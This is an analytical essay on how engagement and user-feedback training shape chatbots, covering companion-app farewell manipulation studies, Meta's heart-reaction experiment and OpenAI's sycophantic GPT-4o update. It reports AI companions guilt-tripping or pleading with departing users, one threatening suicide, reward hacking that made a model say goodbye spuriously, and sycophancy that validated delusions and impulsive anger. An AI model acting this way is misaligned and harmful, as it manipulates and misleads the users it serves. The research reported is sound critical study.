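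A panel of judges sorted people by their apparent motive for talking to Zo. The largest group, who simply enjoyed conversation, averaged 4 sessions of about 18 exchanges. People who wanted a friend averaged 12 sessions of 23 exchanges, and those who treated Zo as a girlfriend averaged 10 sessions of 40. Many of the friendship seekers seemed to be young people who complained of rejection and bullying, although the logs did not record ages. They would count as Zo's greatest successes by session length and retention, but neither measure could show whether Zo comforted them or was a substitute for finding friends.

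Newer companions remember past conversations, so they lack the forgetfulness that may have driven people away from Zo. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that such memory makes users feel understood and encourages them to continue. It describes a loop in which emotional reliance leads to more use, which deepens the reliance.

### When a user says goodbye

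A farewell is one of the few times a user says plainly that they want to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond to farewells. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used guilt, curiosity, pleading or similar pressure to keep the user from leaving.

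Across the five commercial apps, 37.4 percent of replies did so. The share was 59 percent at PolyBuzz, 57 at Talkie, 31 at Replika, 26.5 at Character.ai and 13.5 at Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

Chai's low figure doesn't fit a simple version of the critique. A reward model trained on continuation should give a higher score to a reply that delays the goodbye, yet Chai, which published this method, had the lowest rate of the five. Its models had probably changed a lot by 2025. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the manipulative replies come from training or from the instructions developers write for the characters. Their audit shows that the practice is common, but it doesn't prove that training on conversation length causes it.

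They also tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then sent a farewell. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. After the friendly goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When Jessie said she wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics increased both measures by less.

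Much of this extra activity came from people who were trying to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75 percent of them the user repeated that he was leaving. Others were annoyed, or were being polite as they would be with a person. One participant asked Jessie whether she was threatening him. Chai's continuation rule with K = 1 would label Jessie's message a 1, for engaging, after any of these replies. Similarly, when Zo stopped responding for a while as a penalty for abuse, the angriest users usually kept cursing at it.

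If people act as they say they would, a retention test would reject the crudest manipulation but keep the kind that works best. Companies might expect the test to weed out all such tactics because users will abandon an app that treats them badly. De Freitas and colleagues asked another 1,137 people to read a short exchange and rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 when the companion pleaded that it needed the user, and 74 when it pretended to grab the user's arm. The most effective tactic, promising one more thing, averaged 43, which is no worse than the neutral goodbye.

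These participants were strangers to the companion and were paid to take part. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed them into further conversation, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. These cases show that the pressure can go far beyond prolonging a chat by a minute, but the study can't establish how common it is, since the sample was small and the researchers approached some participants because they had posted about their relationships online.

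### Is engagement the purpose of an entertainment product?

Chai's defense is that a companion app exists to entertain. Irvine and colleagues say that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often, so usage measures how well the app entertains. They add that asking people for their judgment is subjective, expensive and hard to do at scale.

In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder William Beauchamp says his first bots offered news and recipes, and nobody wanted them. Then his sister built a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 users who spent an average of 20 minutes there. He concluded that people wanted fun, and someone to talk to at 3 a.m. who would reply at once and not judge them. In MLST's sponsored episode, he compares AI companions to children's dolls.

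Part of this is persuasive. A good novel can keep someone reading past midnight, and a playful conversation has no external result, like working code, by which to judge it. Ekstrand and Willemsen themselves accept behavioral data for many film services. Companion apps may also do some good, since earlier research by De Freitas and other colleagues found that they reduce loneliness.

But Netflix, the source of Hunt's example of the two subscribers, is an entertainment product too. A company that aims to entertain needs to know whether people are enjoying themselves, and De Freitas and colleagues found that engagement can rise while enjoyment does not. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing again produced many more messages. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but the expected pleasure of continuing stayed at about 57. The question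 was about how people felt just after Jessie's reply, so some may have enjoyed the extra minutes more than they expected. Still, the result contradicts the assumption that people stay because they are enjoying themselves.

The defense also covers only part of what Chai offers. Someone who opens a therapist bot may want relief more than amusement. A good therapist hopes that the client will eventually stop coming, but a retention test would count a user who recovered and left as a loss.

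Beauchamp says that too much Instagram leaves people feeling sad and lonely, whereas they can play with an AI for as long as they like and feel that they have a friend. He offers no data. Even if he is right, feeling bad after an evening on Instagram is useful because it may prompt a person to cut down. A user who feels he has been with a friend doesn't have that reason to cut down, even if the evening did him no good.

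Chai's testing has since moved toward asking users what they think. According to Beauchamp, the company now has 5,000 users rate each new model and ranks the models by how engaging or entertaining people find them. This takes about three hours instead of 30 days. Ratings let users express their preferences more directly, but users give them within hours of first trying a model, too early to know whether talking to it for a month would be good for them.

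## Meta's experiment with heart reactions

While Chai learned mostly from what its users did, Meta tried learning from what users said they liked. Han and colleagues collected the hearts users had given the Meta AI chatbot's answers, trained a reward model to predict them, and then trained the chatbot to write answers that would get more. A heart is an expressed signal, so the complaint that developers ignore what people say does not apply. Yet the chatbot also learned to say goodbye to people who had just greeted it.

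### Why Meta chose the heart

Users of Meta AI could react to an answer with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

Users send about one heart for every thousand messages from the assistant. Hearts cluster in conversations where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and users often send one to end a conversation warmly.

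Han and colleagues measured long-term satisfaction by retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after the first day. They estimated how the odds of retention (the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving) varied with the reactions a person gave on that first day. They controlled for the number of prompts the person had sent and their use of image generation.

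| First-day reaction | Odds of retention when its ratio is 10 percentage points higher |
|---|---|
| Heart | multiplied by 1.08 |
| Thumbs-up | multiplied by 1.05 |
| Thumbs-down | multiplied by 0.93 |

If 30 in 100 new users normally stay, the estimate implies that about 31.6 in 100 stay among those whose heart ratio is ten points higher. The same difference in thumbs-up implies 31 in 100, so the heart's advantage is slight. Han and colleagues call all three results statistically significant but give no margins of error, so it is unclear whether hearts predict retention better than thumbs-up do.

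The figures also compare different people rather than different assistants. Someone who likes the chatbot from the first day may both send hearts and come back for that reason. In that case, an assistant that got more hearts from everyone would not necessarily keep users longer.

### From hearts to a reward

Han and colleagues trained the reward model on one million answers, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. They labeled an answer 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 otherwise. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so they included extra answers with hearts until these made up 10 percent of the data. The resulting model scores an answer that received a heart higher than one that did not about 85 percent of the time.

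Because users react to one answer at a time, the reward model might learn which conversations attract hearts rather than which answers deserve them. Han and colleagues tested this on a public set of annotators' comparisons by discarding one answer from each pair and labeling the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers ranked pairs with accuracy only about 3 percent lower than a standard one.

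In that test, however, every label came from an annotator's judgment. In the Meta AI data, a 0 could mean that the user disliked the answer, liked it without reacting, or never uses reactions. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the general problem that a lack of feedback does not imply dislike and that some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction.

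Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger model from Meta's Llama family. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and a reward model scored them. Training then made the model more likely to produce the highest-scoring answer, with a penalty for becoming too different from the original model. Unlike Chai's selection among four responses, this training changed how the model wrote.

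All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, using reward models trained on annotators' judgments. The weight on hearts was zero in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

### More hearts, less help

The reward model was good at predicting how users would react to a new version of the assistant. Han and colleagues used it to score answers to the same 10,000 prompts from ten earlier versions, none of them trained directly for hearts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that A/B tests had recorded. A developer can therefore estimate whether a release will gain or lose hearts before any user sees it.

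The three new versions then went to random groups of users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

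The 28 percent gain is small in absolute terms, about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000, but it is too large to be due to chance. The moderate version's gain is less certain, since the margin of error runs from under 1 to almost 19 percent. The true margin is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many hearts.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. The RLHF formula from the first section gives a better idea of the size. If the helpfulness scores are well calibrated, a gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would choose the baseline's answer over the aggressive version's in about 56 percent of comparisons. For the moderate version,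 the figure is about 52 percent.

Safety violations probably rose because the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart when the assistant turns them down. *WildReward* (2026) reports similar user behavior in public logs of ChatGPT conversations, where users complained about correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this had little effect, and they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

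The most visible change was in tone. Answers became bubblier and had more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

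The aggressive version overused phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People who are pleased with a conversation often send a heart as they leave, and the last message is often a farewell. The heart may be thanks for the whole conversation, but it is recorded as a label on the goodbye. Training then made goodbyes more common, whether or not the user was leaving.

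Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure. Both heart-trained versions also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

Chai's continuation rule has the opposite bias, toward ending replies with questions, and neither reward depends on whether the user wants to stop. The worry that engagement training keeps people in long sessions therefore does not fit Meta's experiment well. Someone who chats late into the night might benefit from a friendly goodbye. The people harmed are those who still need help, such as the user whose unclear message called for a question.

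### Retention as the test of a heart

Ekstrand and Willemsen wanted developers to use stated preferences because behavior can mislead. Han and colleagues used a stated preference, but they chose it partly because it correlates with retention, which is itself a behavior. The contented Netflix subscriber and the one neglecting his life would both count as retained.

This could bias the choice of signal. Suppose some users become attached to the assistant in a way they would regret on reflection, and they send many hearts and return often. Their attachment would then favor the heart over the thumbs-up in a comparison with retention. The concern is plausible because hearts do cluster in conversations where people bond with the AI, but the published figures cannot show how much of the correlation between hearts and retention comes from such users.

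The damage is limited here because Meta used retention to help choose among three expressed signals and did not train the model to bring people back. Meta also favored the heart for its availability and clear meaning. Still, a more independent check would have been to survey some users a week later about whether the assistant had helped them, and choose the reaction that best predicted their answers.

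The experiment also did not establish that more hearts lead to more returning users. Han and colleagues report no retention results from their A/B test, and their estimate of the link between hearts and retention suggests that any effect would have been tiny. If the heart ratio means hearts per answer, the aggressive version raised it by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the estimated odds ratio of 1.08 for every ten percentage points would imply an increase of about 0.02 percent in the odds of retention. The A/B test counted hearts, which the model had been trained to increase, so it could confirm that the training worked but not that users were better off.

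### The people who never send a heart

With so few hearts, a small group can determine the result. For example, if 5 percent of users gave a heart to one answer in 50, everyone else gave none, and all users received the same number of answers, the overall rate would be 0.1 percent, as it was at Meta. A version that raised the rate among the 5 percent by 28 percent while irritating everybody else would also raise the overall rate by 28 percent, as the aggressive version did. Han and colleagues do not report how many people sent the hearts.

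Users who never react still appear in the training data, but every answer they receive gets a 0, so the reward model can't learn from these labels which answers they liked.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) estimates how misleading voluntary ratings can be. The study simulated thumbs ratings on a public dataset, treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, and made ratings more likely on some topics and from unhappy users. The simple average of the ratings missed the true share of good answers by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points by weighting each topic by how common it was and using rough knowledge of how readily people respond. These numbers do not transfer directly to Meta, whose hearts record only approval. The correction must also rely on assumptions about people who leave no rating.

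Some evidence suggests that a bubbly tone may not suit most users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 ChatGPT users from public logs of their conversations. The model classified 84.5 percent as preferring serious, formal and professional answers, and 4.9 percent as preferring casual, friendly and humorous ones. These preferences are only inferred, and people who chat with Meta AI may be more playful, but the results give some reason to doubt that the people who send hearts are representative of other users.

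### Do annotators represent users any better?

Han and colleagues could reply that annotators, who work from researchers' guidelines, are unrepresentative too. Hearts are rare, but each one comes from a person who had the conversation and knew what they wanted from it. Jin and colleagues, whose study also came from Meta, add that annotators judge isolated exchanges, while real users have long histories and changing needs.

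*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) offers some support for this. It compares revised answers that a model wrote with and without access to a user's feedback. The model was much more likely to fix the problem when it had the feedback, but other language models acting as judges often preferred the revision that had not fixed it. A user can therefore know something about an answer that an outside judge misses. However, the judges were language models instead of human annotators, and feedback that explains a problem carries far more information than a heart.

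Meta's experiment provides only indirect evidence on the point. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, but helpfulness scores fell when training gave more weight to hearts. This could mean that annotators undervalue warmth, or that users reward charm at the expense of substance. A direct test would have asked a random sample of users to compare answers from both versions and choose the ones they preferred. Without one, the experiment shows that users and annotators reward different things, but not that users are right. The annotators' scores were also the only part of the reward that could reflect the quality of answers to people who never react.

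Han and colleagues also argue that other rewards can constrain the heart signal. They say the gain of up to 28 percent came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their figures for the aggressive version contradict this. The moderate version fits the claim better because it lost little helpfulness and they saw no repeated farewells. But the share of its answers containing "bye" nearly tripled, it asked half as many follow-up questions, and its safety violations rose as much as the aggressive version's.

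One likely reason is that each reward had its own set of prompts. For prompts in the heart set, training compared answers by their heart scores and did not require them to score well on helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest that future training should reward hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. A goodbye would then be rewarded when the user was leaving, but not when they had just asked for something.

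Researchers also had to notice the farewells by reading conversations and decide they were a fault even though users had rewarded them. That decision was sensible, but it limits how far the experiment meets the critics' demand that users have a say in the goals, because Meta decided how much weight to give users' hearts and when to disregard them.

### Meta's later work

Jin and colleagues train models on what users write instead of on reactions such as hearts. They analyzed a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations and found that in 26.5 percent of user messages, the user tried a request again and clarified it or indicated what the last answer lacked. Only 1.25 percent expressed praise. A language model revises the unsatisfactory answer using the user's comment, and training then favors the revision over the original. Such comments are much more common than hearts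 and often include a reason, so developers have to guess less.

In a small blind test, ten people compared 50 answers each and chose the retrained model's answer about 73 percent of the time. Training on comments from 1,268 users also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users, which supports the argument that a few people cannot represent many. But the comments needed screening. In automated tests, the method gained 23.4 percentage points when reward models first removed poor examples, and only 2.5 points without this step.

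Meta went back to relying on annotators for its AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model. The researchers trained models to predict hearts, thumbs and whether a user would continue the conversation, and concluded that these were "unsuitable for direct optimization" in reinforcement learning. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. They also rewarded the final answer rather than useful clarifying questions, so the model trained to predict thumbs scored wordy answers above questions. The researchers used annotators' comparisons as the main reward, and used predictions of thumbs-up and continuation only to help choose training examples.

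This weakens Han and colleagues' case for training directly on reactions, at least for social chat. But the annotators at this stage ranked answers by how engaging they were, and Meta judged each new version in a seven-day A/B test of how regularly people used the characters and how much active users interacted with them. The largest gains were 8.8 percent on the first measure and 19.4 percent on the second. Nie and colleagues report no survey of whether users were glad they had spent the extra time. Behavior was the main test of success for the characters, whereas in the heart experiment it had only helped Meta choose which reaction to train on.

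## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta's team for AI characters decided against training directly on predicted thumbs ratings, but OpenAI had used thumbs ratings as a reward in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later explained how the release had happened. Journalists have since interviewed employees, and their accounts differ from the company's on some points.

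### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential.

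OpenAI lists more serious faults than flattery: the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Someone furious with his brother may give a thumbs-up to an answer that takes his side, and regret the rating only after sending the message the answer encouraged him to write.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. All users were back on an older model by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

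Part of the problem may have been in the model's instructions rather than its training. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt, which included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, GPT-4o was instructed to adapt to each user as well as rewarded for pleasing them. But OpenAI withdrew the model even after changing the prompt, so it evidently did not think new instructions were enough.

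### What OpenAI says went wrong in training

OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. In the first, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI's second explanation is more specific and more cautious. The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI says each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy" when combined. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift". It had also seen sycophancy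 get worse with memory in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that the thumbs ratings probably contributed to the problem.

Changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the primary reward puts a frank answer 4 points ahead of a flattering one, thumbs ratings favor the flattering answer by 2.5 points, and a second change favors it by 2. The frank answer still wins by 1.5 or 2 points with either change alone, but loses by half a point with both. OpenAI normally tests many small adjustments independently before it combines them, so a reversal like this would appear only in the combined model.

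These numbers are invented, because OpenAI disclosed neither the weights nor what the primary reward measures. OpenAI could have tested the effect of the thumbs reward by training the same model again without it and comparing the two, but it reported no such comparison in either post. The next section covers simulations in which researchers trained models on user approval under controlled conditions, which gives better evidence of what the signal does by itself.

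The thumbs reward was also less of a break with the past than the longer explanation suggests. In its first post, OpenAI said it regularly used thumbs ratings to teach its models how to apply its principles. Before the April update, GPT-4o had also learned from millions of choices users made between side-by-side responses. OpenAI called this method LUPO internally, for "local user preference optimization", according to the Wall Street Journal article that ziyunli quotes. Early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked them, so engineers kept relying on the method. Some employees had warned that using it too much could make the model unsafe.

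OpenAI still considers the ratings useful and points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This agrees with Chai's experience with star ratings, where low scores helped identify better responses and top scores did not. A developer could therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find faults without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up. This would still carry some risk, because people also give a thumbs-down to truths they don't want to hear.

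### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests on fixed sets of questions, safety tests, trials by its own experts and an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI could block a release based on the safety tests, but these dealt mainly with harm caused by malicious users. It did not require any test for sycophancy before release, even though its written rules for the model prohibited it. Fortune quotes the rule that the assistant exists to help the user, "not flatter them".

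The automated tests generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the model, citing the positive signals from users. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to detecting the problem. It counted thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to increase, so a flattering model could do well in the test for the same reason it had done well in training. Meta's heart experiment had the same weakness. OpenAI's test also measured side-by-side choices and usage patterns, but a pleasing answer can improve those results too. The critics' third claim was about A/B tests that measure behavior. OpenAI's test also included judgments that users gave deliberately, and it still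 did not reveal the sycophancy.

It is less obvious why people liked the update during the test but complained about it after the release. Compliments that pleased them at first may have become irritating with repetition over several days. They may also have valued the praise less once they saw that everyone got it. A person in an A/B test sees only their own answers, so they can't tell whether others get the same praise. After the release, people posted their conversations online, and users could see that ChatGPT praised strangers' bad ideas as much as their own.

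OpenAI gave no figures for the A/B test or the complaints, so it is possible that most users never changed their minds and that the complaints came from a vocal minority. The update would still have been a mistake if the model's responses urged people to act on impulse, even if most users liked it.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. This gives its employees more power to overrule users' ratings, which seems to go against the critics' demand that users have a say. But OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase for interested users to give direct feedback before some releases. These volunteers are not typical users, but they can explain what bothers them, which they can't do with a thumbs button.

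### What the New York Times found

The New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, published in November 2025, describes how the same update was developed inside OpenAI. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, then clearly won the A/B test. The reporters' account differs from OpenAI's in several places.

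| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily |
| Testers' concerns | Some felt the behavior was slightly off; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
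| Cause | Several changes together weakened the primary reward | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
| Version restored | An earlier one with "more balanced responses" | GG, from late March, which was also sycophantic |

The accounts of the testers' concerns are hard to reconcile. Three employees told the reporters about the Slack channel, and a member of the tone team said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Both accounts could be accurate if employees discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result. If the reporters are right, the company's tests did find the fault, and managers gave it less weight than the usage figures.

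The figure for daily returns comes from four employees, and OpenAI's posts mention only "usage patterns". The figure matters to the critique because return visits are trusted more than session length. At Chai, conversation length and retention favored different versions of the chatbot, so a developer could see that something was wrong. At OpenAI, stated preferences and return visits both favored HH, but flattery can raise both, so their agreement could not rule out a problem.

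OpenAI had not always given return visits so much weight. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues were used to judging their work by how impressive it was, and asked why usage mattered.

OpenAI kept GG in use because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. But GG was one of "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic, so withdrawing HH returned users to a milder form of the problem. The thumbs reward introduced in late April cannot be the whole explanation for the sycophancy, since GG came before it.

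The same caution applies to the worst harm in the investigation. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain a pattern that lasted through spring and summer. A collection of cases also cannot show how often such crises happen, or how many of these people would have had one anyway. But the cases do show how serious the harm can be when a chatbot agrees with someone who is losing touch with reality.

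In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional ideas. Two months later, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to the memo that set the target of increasing daily users by 5 percent. These events suggest that a company that reduces flattery can come under pressure to restore some of it to keep usage up, but they don't prove that OpenAI's engineers restored any.

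### Do paid annotators reward flattery too?

In its explanation, OpenAI assumes that its primary reward restrained sycophancy until the other changes weakened that reward's influence. But ordinary RLHF may already encourage flattery, because paid annotators also like agreement. If so, replacing users' ratings with annotators' judgments would not remove the problem.

The main evidence comes from before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that were trained on human feedback. All five were sycophantic. They praised a text more if the user said he liked it, and they often apologized and changed a correct answer when the user questioned it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but stressed that he was unsure, accuracy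 fell by up to 27 percent.

To find out whether annotators were responsible, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers that annotators had compared for Anthropic. A language model described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest influences, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favored truthful answers, which would discourage agreeing with users who were wrong.

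Training on these judgments also had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the answers it chose were less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeating users' mistakes became more common. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed.

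More recent models have the same tendency. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Myra Cheng and her colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. A fault this widespread can't depend on one company's decision to train on thumbs ratings.

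This explains why assistants are sycophantic in general, but not why GPT-4o suddenly became more sycophantic in April 2025. If annotators' preferences had been the only cause, users would not have noticed a change that weekend. The two explanations are compatible, since annotators' preferences could produce moderate sycophancy and user ratings could then increase it.

Users may also reward flattery more than annotators do. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed paid workers two answers to a person with a mistaken belief, one that explained the error and one that agreed with him persuasively. The workers usually preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They did not hold the mistaken belief themselves, which the researchers expected to make their judgments more reliable. A ChatGPT user rating an answer about his own belief does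 not have that advantage, and neither did the people in Cheng's experiments who discussed their own conflicts.

Annotators are therefore better placed to resist flattery, but users know more about what they needed, and neither advantage substitutes for the other.

### How users detect flattery

Not everyone enjoys being flattered. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 in a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy, because many people complain about flattery without knowing that term.

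Some users recognized the sycophancy from stock phrases, such as an opening line that called an ordinary question excellent. Others tested for it by proposing an idea they knew to be bad, submitting their own writing as someone else's, or asking a rival assistant the same question. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup gave it weak business proposals, and it supported every one.

All these methods require more than one reply or some outside knowledge. A person who rates a single reply usually has neither, so he may dislike flattery and still give a thumbs-up to a reply that flatters him. One user in the study had felt sure his project would succeed because ChatGPT praised it. When he learned that the chatbot flattered people, he lost confidence and gave up the project. Any thumbs-up he gave before then would still count as approval in OpenAI's records.

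A rough count of emotional words classified 9.46 percent of the forum discussions as seriously concerned about sycophancy and 9.96 percent as positive toward it or related behavior. These figures are weak evidence of what users in general think, since people who post about ChatGPT are unusual and word-counting software can misread a sentence. Still, they make it hard to claim that nearly all users want flattery or that nearly all hate it.

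The steps some users took in response are more informative. About 8 percent of the discussions concerned custom instructions or prompts for making ChatGPT less agreeable, and several people had told it to challenge their reasoning. Users who write such instructions express a preference about future conversations before they see the answers. This is closer than a thumbs-up to what Ekstrand and Willemsen wanted from users. Developers could also use these instructions as evidence when deciding how the default model should behave, although only a minority of users change their settings.

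User complaints are a poor guide to subtler sycophancy. Reddit users often detected flattery by its gushing tone, but Cheng and her colleagues found that a neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce the effect of an affirming answer on people's judgment. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made participants up to 28 percent less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. A company that responds only to complaints might therefore tone down the gushing without fixing the bad advice.

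### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-4o's most loyal users are a harder case. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately cut off access to GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days Altman restored the old model for paying customers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that thousands of messages about the model arrived during a live podcast with Altman. Some users tried to build their own copies. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

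These people had used GPT-4o for months, knew the alternatives and said publicly what they wanted, so the usual objection to a thumbs-up, that it records a momentary reaction, does not apply to them. If users should have a say in a system's goals, a developer needs a reason for ignoring these people.

Some of them may also have benefited. Noshin and colleagues found people who said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognize abuse or get through a mental health crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated or neurodivergent people could use a friendly chatbot to practice social skills. She also warned that some users would grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend.

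That grief could be a sign of real value or of dependence, and a sincere plea to keep the model would sound the same either way. The two Netflix subscribers raised the same problem, except that the evidence there was viewing hours rather than what people said. Asking people what they want does not solve this problem if the product has changed what they want. It would have been better to ask GPT-4o's users whether it had improved the rest of their lives, including their relationships with other people.

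The risks were serious enough that a company could reasonably refuse some requests. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. The lawsuits don't establish that the model caused the harm. But the people who suffered most probably didn't join a campaign to save the model, so the campaign could not represent them.

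The number of remaining users is also inconclusive. OpenAI said 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, or about 100,000 people by Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate. By then OpenAI had replaced it as the default and restricted it to paying customers, so more people might have chosen it if they could.

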